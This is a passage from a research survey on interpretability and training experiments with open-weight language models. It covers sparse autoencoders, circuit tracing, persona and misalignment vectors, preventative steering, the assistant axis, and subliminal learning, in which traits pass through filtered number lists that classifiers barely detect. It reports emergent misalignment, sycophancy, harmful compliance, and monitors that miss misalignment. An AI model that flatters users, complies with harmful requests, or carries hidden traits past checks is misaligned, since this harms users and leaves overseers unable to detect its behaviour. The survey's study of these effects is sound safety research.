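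Ruhaan Chopra, an independent researcher, used Google's ready-made SAEs in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference, arithmetic word problems, safety and using software tools. The study compares activations before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 22, the deepest of the three layers tested, the raw activations had a similarity of at least 0.96. But the similarity of the SAE latents there was only 0.56 after training on logical inference and about 0.71 after training on arithmetic or safety. Chopra concludes that stable raw activations hide a lot of change.

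This contrast is less striking than it looks. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16 degrees, which isn't negligible, and thresholds magnify small changes in the activations. In the earlier two-number example, moving the activation from (3, 0.4) to (3, 0.6) switches on the second latent. After this small change, the similarity is 0.998 for the raw activations and 0.981 for the latents. The SAE may also fit the fine-tuned model less well than it fits the original.

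Chopra's most interesting claim, that safety training mainly affects early layers, has weak support. It relies on counts of 30 altered latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method picks the top ten latents for each unusual direction of change, so the counts only show that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarity measure, where a lower score means more change, safety training changed the latents much more at layer 22 (0.71) than at layer 7 (0.90).

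The evidence for side effects is more suggestive. After training on logical inference, 4 of the 10 most altered latents at layer 22 related to computer code, which was not part of the task. Ten latents from one small model is very little data, but a researcher relying on the model's answers might never have thought to check whether its representation of code had changed.

SAEs can also help change how a model generalizes. Marks et al. (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, improved a classifier's generalization by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to its task. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used an SAE to choose data for training GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI, to handle text with typos. The method scored each example by how unusual the model's activations were. Fine-tuning on fairly unusual examples improved performance on new typo-filled text more than fine-tuning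 on the most ordinary examples.

### Open tools for tracing circuits

An SAE can show that a concept is present in an activation, but not how the model uses the concept to reach an answer. Anthropic developed circuit tracing to show this and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private. In May 2025, Anthropic released an open version for other models. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the software (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore models' features without writing code.

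Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* how their software builds an attribution graph, a network that leads from the words of a prompt through latents to the likely next tokens. The software replaces each MLP with a transcoder, runs the model on the prompt, and then holds the attention patterns and a few other nonlinear parts fixed. This makes each latent's score a linear function of the latents before it, so the software can calculate exactly how much each latent contributed directly to each later one. The graph also includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The user removes the weakest connections, labels the remaining latents and then alters some of them to test the explanation.

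Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this by asking Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a group of latents for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests the model worked out the state first. They then suppressed the Texas latents and amplified a group for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, also found shortcuts leading directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model doesn't rely only on working out the state first.

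The 2025 version of *circuit-tracer* supported Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its PyPI page also lists Gemma 3 models up to 27B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, but someone published that package from a copy of the project, not from the official repository. Neuronpedia (2026) reports that the software can now also use transcoders trained by a team at Meta. The smallest models run on a free online GPU.

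Here the labs' use of open models clearly helped other researchers, and the labs helped each other too. Anthropic's first graphs of Gemma relied on transcoders from Google's original Gemma Scope. The nonprofit EleutherAI and the company Goodfire wrote their own versions of the graphing method, and Lindsey and colleagues say these versions reproduced many of the original findings. By the time of their post, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the behaviors they could study in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's graphs of Claude, although they can check that the method works on Gemma 2 2B.

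The method also has limits for studying generalization. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers, which is what researchers studying generalization usually want to know. Transcoders may even obscure the general rule. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show what looks like a lookup table. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, because the software holds attention fixed. Sometimes so much of a graph passes through error nodes that researchers can't trace the important steps.

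### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Researchers have no agreed way to tell a good SAE from a bad one, as Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 and McDougall and colleagues repeated in 2025. Both teams measured how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its real activations, and how much of the activations' variation the SAE leaves unexplained. The scores depend on the text. The first suite did best on mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because its training text was mostly English. A researcher who fine-tunes Gemma on unusual data may therefore be using the SAE where it is least accurate.

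Whether skip connections improve transcoders can also depend on the measure. McDougall and colleagues found that skip transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output better and, on an example prompt, give more compact graphs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends them as "strictly beneficial". Lindsey and colleagues also found that skip connections reduced reconstruction error in GPT-2. But when they judged transcoders by how much of a graph's influence passes through latents instead of error nodes, the skip versions were usually no better and often worse. They saw some advantage in a small Llama model, so the result may also depend on the model.

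An even bigger worry is that an SAE with good reconstruction may not be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's own interpretability team, tested SAEs on a generalization problem, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to build the detector. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a single direction in the raw activations, did better and took little compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and bad data, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

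These results are credible, partly because some of the researchers had a stake in the opposite answer. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both Gemma Scope releases and both studies. The Google team's own tests and parallel work led it to lower the priority of fundamental research on SAEs for the time being.

Google released the second suite anyway, hoping that other researchers would find it useful. McDougall and colleagues were encouraged by the quality of the open research that used the first suite. They are more excited about using existing SAEs to trace circuits and debug strange behavior, including emergent misalignment, than about inventing new kinds.

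The best argument for SAEs in generalization research is that they can help researchers decide what to look for. A linear probe needs labeled examples of a known concept, such as harmful intent, and a persona vector starts from a chosen trait. An experimenter who has fine-tuned a model on insecure code may not know which traits to test, and an SAE can supply a list of candidates. Lindsey and colleagues make this distinction between methods that generate hypotheses and methods that test them, and consider the two complementary.

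But SAEs have a simple competitor here as well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ways of finding unknown differences between two versions of Google's production model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one using an SAE and the other using a language model to propose differences. Both found that the newer version used more tables, and a manual check confirmed that tables appeared in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. The language model described this as presenting organized information, while the SAE method identified the table's vertical bars and hyphens. The two methods were about equally accurate, and their findings were about equally interesting. The SAE might do better when a change inside a model rarely shows up in its answers, which is also when a safety researcher would need it most. McDougall and colleagues list finding tasks that compare SAEs with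 simple baselines among the open problems for users of the new suite.

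## Experiments on activations: persona vectors and the assistant axis

Researchers can make a persona vector with about 2,000 short answers and a subtraction, without a sparse autoencoder. The group from Anthropic's fellows program made vectors for seven traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists them as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor as supplementary cases. Later work by outsiders suggests that the vectors are easy to reproduce but less dependable for controlling a model's behavior than early reports implied.

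### How to extract and use a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte reran the group's procedure on both models in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). A language model writes 40 questions that might bring out the trait, 20 for building the vector and 20 for testing it. It also writes five instructions to show the trait and five to do the opposite. Pairing each instruction with each of the 20 questions for building the vector gives 100 prompts of each kind. The open model answers every prompt ten times, for 1,000 answers of each kind. Judge models then score the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or didn't follow the instruction.

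For each remaining answer *x*, the researchers average the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens in the answer. If *h*(*x*) is this average, *D*⁺ the set of answers that show the trait and *D*⁻ the set that don't, the persona vector is the difference between the two means:

*v* = (1/|*D*⁺|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*D*⁻|) Σ *h*(*x*)

Both sets answer the same questions, so most of what relates to topic and grammar should cancel out. The remainder should mostly reflect the trait, although it can also reflect other differences between the two sets of instructions.

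For example, suppose activations have only two numbers. Two sycophantic answers have average activations of (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two frank answers have (1, −1) and (3, 1). The group means are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so the sycophancy vector is their difference, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector *v̂* = (0.6, 0.8).

**Monitoring** means measuring how far an activation lies along the vector, using the projection *h*·*v̂*. The projections average 6.2 for the sycophantic answers and 1.2 for the frank ones. A new answer at (4, 2) has a projection of 4.0, slightly above the midpoint of 3.7, so the model may be flattering the user.

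**Steering** adds a multiple of the vector while the model writes:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

With *α* = 0.5, an activation at (2, 0) moves to (3.5, 2), halfway to the sycophantic average. If *α* is too far from zero in either direction, the text becomes incoherent.

To **assess fine-tuning**, Drake and Eberstadt run the model on the same prompts before and after training, subtract the average activations to get the drift Δ, and compute Δ·*v̂*. In the example, a drift of (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2, which suggests more sycophancy. A drift of (4, −3) is more than twice as long but has a projection of 0, so the size of the drift alone would be a misleading measure of sycophancy.

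In the Qwen2.5-32B models, the direction of drift matched the difference in behavior between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Rank-1 LoRA on insecure code moved the model toward the misaligned direction (cosine +0.17), while full fine-tuning on the same code moved it slightly away (−0.10). Both cosines are small, so most of the change from fine-tuning was in other directions.

The original group also projected training data onto its vectors to find problems before training. They tried this on real-world datasets such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that the method flagged examples that promote evil, sycophancy or hallucination, including some that looked harmless to people or that a language-model judge missed.

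But a developer who monitors a single "misalignment vector" could miss other kinds of misalignment and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Drake and Eberstadt extracted misalignment directions from Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They corrected for the tendency of all activations to vary in certain directions, which makes unrelated vectors look alike. The closest pair, code and medical advice, then had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, and no other pair exceeded 0.12. Repeated training runs on the same code data gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs don't explain the low similarity between datasets. Removing the code direction from the medical model also did not remove its misalignment.

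### How well the vectors control behavior

Plain steering is weaker than telling the model what to do. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two at equal coherence, because stronger steering tends to raise the trait but also garble the text. Averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, steering with a persona vector at one layer scored 30.2 out of 100 on Llama and 34.8 on Qwen, while written instructions scored 95.7 and 71.6.

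One reason may be that an instruction changes the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while plain steering adds the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a version that learns how strongly to steer at each token and acts at every layer. It scored 96.4 on Llama and 83.9 on Qwen. But steering with constant strength at every layer did nearly as well (91.3 and 83.6) when they trained its vectors to imitate the effect of instructions. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the training and the extra layers, not from varying the strength by token.

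**Carrying over to new tasks.** A vector that works on the questions used to build it may fail on other tasks. In July 2026, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as formal tone, emojis and rhyme, in the same Qwen and Llama models (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*). For each vector, they tried different layers and strengths on short general questions and kept the most effective setting that left the text coherent. They then applied the vectors to 125 summarization and 100 email-writing tasks.

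Some styles barely appeared even on the original questions. The vectors for bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective in both models, while those for rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works better for styles that affect a whole response than for rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines. This is consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's observation that plain steering applies the same strength at every token.

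Many vectors then lost strength on the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Vectors for second-person narration and for headers transferred poorly in both models, though the one for tweet style became more effective. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because GPT-4.1-mini scored the original questions from 0 to 100 while GPT-4o scored the new tasks on a five-point scale. Combining vectors also weakened them, even on the original questions. Using two at once lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method of combination. When four were combined on the new tasks, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles.

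Subbiah and colleagues warn that vectors may be just as unreliable for monitoring models or screening training data when the text differs from the questions used to build them. This warning is an inference, since they tested only steering. It matters for research on generalization because the datasets that worry researchers, such as insecure code, are very different from short questions about public speaking.

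**A survey of 53 traits.** In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, also from July 2026, Zeng, Emami and Choi used persona vectors to map which traits two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, show by default and which ones steering can bring out. A judge model scored each of the 53 traits from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at steering strengths up to 2.5. They labeled a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 unsteered and gained no more than 10 points from steering, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They labeled the rest "intractable", including any trait for which the method gave no usable vector.

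| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Work as an AI agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out one general trait because the model refused to write the examples the method needs. A vector from a modified copy of the model could still bring that trait out, so a failed extraction doesn't prove a model lacks a trait.

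Steering had the most effect on exaggerated and undesirable styles. Qwen's five most steerable traits included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged 7 of the 17 therapist traits desirable, and 6 of those 7 were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models' defaults reflect the norms of their training, while steering brings out departures from those norms. The labels exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because steering can't raise a trait's score much if it starts at 90.

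They also steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. All 40 combined two steerable traits, and none included a natural trait. This result is reassuring for natural traits, but it depends heavily on the only three in the set.

The survey has other weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, which would show how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model. They also had gpt-oss-20b judge answers, including its own, although its scores followed the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on three traits.

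### Preventative steering and its side effects

Preventative steering uses a vector during fine-tuning instead of afterward. The experimenter adds the trait's vector to the activations throughout training, then removes it:

*h* ← *h* + *cv* (during fine-tuning only)

Adding the vector during training pushes the model toward the trait that the experimenter wants to avoid, but it can also reduce how much the weights change toward that trait. Suppose sycophantic training data favors activations near (5, 4), while the model's activations are at (2, 0). Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to make up the difference of (3, 4). With *c* = 1, the added vector already supplies that difference, so training should change the weights little in that direction. When the experimenter removes the vector, the model should return to roughly (2, 0). The Decoder reports that Anthropic compared this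 to a vaccine.

The alternative is to fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the model runs. Anthropic's researchers found that this also suppresses traits but reduces the model's general ability. They found that preventative steering caused little or no such reduction, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

Two of the original researchers, Chen and Arditi, later compared the methods on a more practical problem in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, suspecting that learning to state unfamiliar facts might also teach a model to make things up. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterward, strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level, cut accuracy to 37%.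 Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount with 79% accuracy, a loss of 14 points rather than 56, and did not lower MMLU scores. In a separate test on harmless medical data, it also had a negligible effect on MMLU.

But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has become more willing to help with dangerous requests. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering for this kind of side effect on the two original models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on data that encourages either sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector, varying *c* from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Their main safety test, HarmBench, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

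| Model | Trait | HarmBench attack success, *c* = 0 to *c* = 3 | Trait score at *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% to 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% to 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% to 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% to 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% to 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% to 48% | 76.4% |

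Hallucination steering greatly reduced harmful compliance on all three models but reduced hallucination itself much less, leaving it at 70% or above. Most of the drop in harmful compliance had occurred by *c* = 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so someone who checked only general ability would have missed the change in safety.

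The sycophancy results depend on the model and the benchmark. On Llama, the HarmBench attack success rate rose, while compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%, while the HarmBench rate ended at its starting value. StrongREJECT scores, which measure how useful a model's harmful answers are, fell on both Qwen models.

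Preventative steering may have produced the large drops in attack success mostly by undoing damage from the fine-tuning. Without steering, the hallucination data left models far more compliant than the sycophancy data did (61% against 8% on Llama). Tang and colleagues didn't run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so it is unclear whether steering restored their normal behavior or made them refuse more than before. They also report no results on harmless requests, so some of the gain could be excessive refusal.

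Each point is a single training run without confidence intervals, which makes the small sycophancy changes hard to interpret. On Llama, HarmBench attack success under hallucination steering fell to 14.5% at *c* = 2.25 and then rose to 22.0% at *c* = 3. One run per setting can't show whether that rise is real or noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points on three models are too large and consistent to dismiss as noise.

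The weak effect on hallucination in Tang and colleagues' audit also doesn't refute Chen and Arditi's finding. Chen and Arditi added the vector at every layer, while Tang and colleagues added it at only one, so the same value of *c* is a much gentler intervention in the audit. The two studies also used different training data.

Drake and Eberstadt found support for the idea behind preventative steering by doing the reverse. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned direction. If training compensates for whatever the experimenter adds, this should make the final model more misaligned, and it did. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average across three training runs, and by at least 23 points in each. Random vectors of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%, at or below each run's unsteered rate, which shows that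 the direction matters. These controls also suggest that almost any added vector might reduce misalignment a little, which is a reason to include random controls in an audit like Tang and colleagues' too.

### The assistant axis

Each persona vector describes one trait. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues asked how a model represents whole characters, and where its usual helpful-assistant character sits among them. They worked through the Anthropic fellows program and MATS, a research program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all much larger than the models in the persona vector work.

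To map the characters a model can play, Lu and colleagues had Claude help write a list of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts telling it to play the part, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded answers that didn't play the role convincingly, then averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for the role. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most. The top 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, while it took 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

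The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' default character lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis more directly, as the average activation in default answers minus the average of the role vectors. They recommend this version for other models, where the main direction of variation might be different.

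Part of the axis seems to predate chat training. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to the base versions of Gemma and Llama, the models more often continued the phrase "My job is to" with helpful human occupations such as therapist or consultant. This fits the early persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in OLMo-3 and again in Apertus-8B.

Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made models more likely to adopt other personas. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, unsteered Qwen described itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after steering it claimed to come from São Paulo. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose. Steering toward the assistant end made all three models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

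Models also moved along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, a term that may suggest too gradual a process. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Some of the drift may reflect users asking increasingly emotional or philosophical questions.

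Coding conversations may also become less stable as they get longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models from 10 organizations and found changes in how they presented themselves during long sessions with coding agents.

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant end leads to harm by asking each model to play a role and then asking it a harmful question. Models that had moved further away complied more often, but the correlations were moderate (0.39 to 0.52), and the role itself mattered a lot. Models playing an angel or a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon was more willing to cause harm. Models close to the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, so the axis may be more useful for recognizing safe states than for identifying dangerous ones.

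**Limiting the movement.** Constant steering can damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues tried intervening only when an activation had moved too far. If *v* is now the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the lowest projection they allow, then:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 2.6. An activation at (1, 0) has a projection of 0.6, which is 2 below *τ*, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves it to (2.2, 1.6). An activation at (5, 4) has a projection of 6.2, so the formula leaves it unchanged. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, although it sets a minimum on the projection.

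They set *τ* at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-playing data and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to role-playing attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a post about the same research, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. They chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones. They report capping results only for Qwen and Llama.

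They also replayed a few long conversations with capping on. In one, an uncapped Llama had encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from the world. The capped model identified the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. These are individual examples with simulated users, but they illustrate a kind of failure that single-question benchmarks would miss.

**The axis in other languages.** *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its English axis, extracted with only 30 roles and 50 questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the original result is easy to reproduce with less data. For the other languages, cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with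 less text on the web. Two separate Swahili runs produced axes with a cosine similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. Poor translation could explain some of it, because a language model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

This is a problem for capping because the average default answer in each of the other 30 languages fell below the English threshold, so the published setting would interfere even with ordinary conversations in those languages. The choice of axis mattered less for steering. In nine languages, pushing the model away from the assistant along the language's own axis made it give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing it along the English axis.

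### Why these experiments need weights, and what held across families

All of these methods read or change activations, so a text-only interface is not enough. Subbiah and colleagues could use Claude to write their questions, but the answers had to come from the model they planned to steer. Preventative steering requires even more access because the experimenter has to change the model's computation during training, which a fine-tuning service that only accepts a dataset doesn't allow.

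Some of the survey results don't depend on access to the weights, however. Zeng and colleagues found that they could guess most of their labels from a model's unsteered answers and whether it agreed to write the examples. This shortcut gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. The full procedure took about 10 GPU-hours per trait on Qwen. Researchers could try the shortcut on a production model through its public interface.

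The extraction method worked in every model family, but the best settings differed between models. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, the typical style vector at layer 20 was about seven times as long in Qwen as in Llama. A steering strength that suits one model could therefore have almost no effect on another, or make it produce gibberish.

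The assistant axis is the most consistent finding. The order of the roles along the main direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of the three models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The second direction was similar in Qwen and Llama, where it ran from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers, but in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones. The third direction varied even more. Yoo and colleagues also found that in all three models the axis depends on how much web text a language has, although the relationship was much weaker in Llama.

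Among single traits, sycophancy and hallucination could be steered in all four of the smaller Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss models. Broader personality traits were less consistent, and many that shifted easily under steering in Qwen3-8B barely shifted in gpt-oss-20b. Preventative steering for hallucination had the side effect of reducing harmful compliance in both model families, while preventative steering for sycophancy had no consistent effect on it.

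None of the three models used to study the assistant axis had reasoning training or was in thinking mode, and none uses the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Lu and colleagues list both gaps as limitations because many widely used products have these features.

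## Experiments on training data: subliminal learning

Subliminal learning changes a model's character through training data that looks meaningless. For example, when a model that favors cats writes lists of numbers and another copy of the same model is trained on those lists, the second copy starts naming cats as its favorite animal. The original experiments mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which outsiders can no longer fine-tune, so most later findings come from open-weight models. The effect is real, but it depends so heavily on the model and the training settings that failing to find it in one setup is only weak evidence that it is absent in another.

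### The protocol

Van der Weijden and colleagues, who reran the original experiment, start with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Only the teacher gets a system prompt telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then show the teacher a few numbers and ask for up to ten more, each from 0 to 999. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, so no word about owls can reach the student. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists and ask it 50 versions of a question such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?"

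As with insecure code, the experiment needs a control for the effects of fine-tuning itself. A control student trains the same way, but on lists from an ordinary copy of the model. The trait has passed from teacher to student if the owl teacher's student names owls more often than the control student does.

A trait teacher's number lists are almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

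### Why a shared starting point helps

The original group offered a mathematical argument for why this works between copies of one model. It assumes that training has moved the teacher's weights a short distance *d* from a starting point *θ*₀, which is also where the student begins. Let *f*(*θ*, *x*) be the model's outputs on an input *x*, and let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes, measured at *θ*₀. If *d* is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately

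*f*(*θ*₀ + *d*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*θ*₀, *x*) + *Jd*

The student learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared difference between their outputs:

*L*(*θ*) = ½‖*f*(*θ*, *x*) − *f*(*θ*₀ + *d*, *x*)‖²

At *θ*₀, the gradient of this loss is *J*ᵀ times the difference in outputs, or about −*J*ᵀ*Jd*. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with a learning rate *η* the student's first step is

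*s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*

and its inner product with the teacher's movement is

*d*·*s* = *ηd*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the direction in which the teacher moved. The product is zero only if *Jd* = 0, meaning the teacher's training didn't change its outputs on *x* to first order. This holds for any *x*, including a list of numbers. Language models use a different loss, which puts another matrix between *J*ᵀ and *J*, but the product still can't be negative.

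If the teacher took a small training step to increase its preference for cats, then *d* points in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on that task. A student step with a positive inner product with *d* therefore slightly reduces the same loss, even though the student was never trained on the task.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. Its fondness for cats is *a*, and the number it writes is *a* + 2*b*, so *J* = (1, 2). Training raises the teacher's *a* by 1, so *d* = (1, 0) and the teacher's number also rises by 1. With *η* = 0.1, the student's first step is 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2), which raises its fondness for cats by 0.1 even though it was trained only on a number. If the student keeps training until its number matches the teacher's, its weights move by (0.2, 0.4) in total. It ends up with a fifth of the teacher's increase in fondness for cats,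 along with a change in *b* that doesn't affect that fondness.

A student from a different base model might compute its number as −*a* + 2*b*. If that number starts out equal to the teacher's original one, the gap is again 1, but the first step is 0.1 × (−1, 2) = (−0.1, 0.2), which makes the student less fond of cats. When the models are unrelated, the direction of the change depends on chance, and over many examples and weights the changes in opposite directions would probably come close to canceling.

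*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem is local. It covers only the student's first step, but a training run has hundreds or thousands of steps, each from a new point with a different *J*, and the student can drift in directions unrelated to the trait. The theorem also puts no useful lower limit on the size of the effect. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover the usual experiment, because a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so *d* is zero and only the input differs.

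In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied what happens after the first training step, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student averaged 55% accuracy on real digits over 100 runs, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing.

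On average, 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition, though the average cosine similarity was only about 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. Weak alignment that lasts through training therefore seems to be enough to teach digit recognition, at least in this network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyzes how a step taken on a noise image changes the prediction for a real digit in the same kind of network. The extra outputs and the digit outputs can affect each other only through the layers they share.

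The theorem shows that a shared start helps, but not that the effect requires one. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave students in a similar digit experiment new random weights in both hidden layers. The students still learned to recognize digits if there were enough extra outputs to copy, and so did a student with a different architecture. Randomizing the student's output layer for digits reduced its accuracy to chance. In these networks, the effect depended on the teacher and student having compatible output layers. This may not carry over directly to language models, which use the same output layer for numbers and animals.

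### The reproduction on three open models

In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues reported results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, which the team filtered and cut to 10,000. They trained five students on each set with rank-8 LoRA, each with its own random seed, and asked every question 100 times. Besides the original ten animals, they tested preferences for actors and politicians, and had teachers continue chess openings instead of number lists.

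Subliminal learning was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and nearly absent in Ministral, regardless of the trait or task. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and traits transferred better through numbers than through chess moves.

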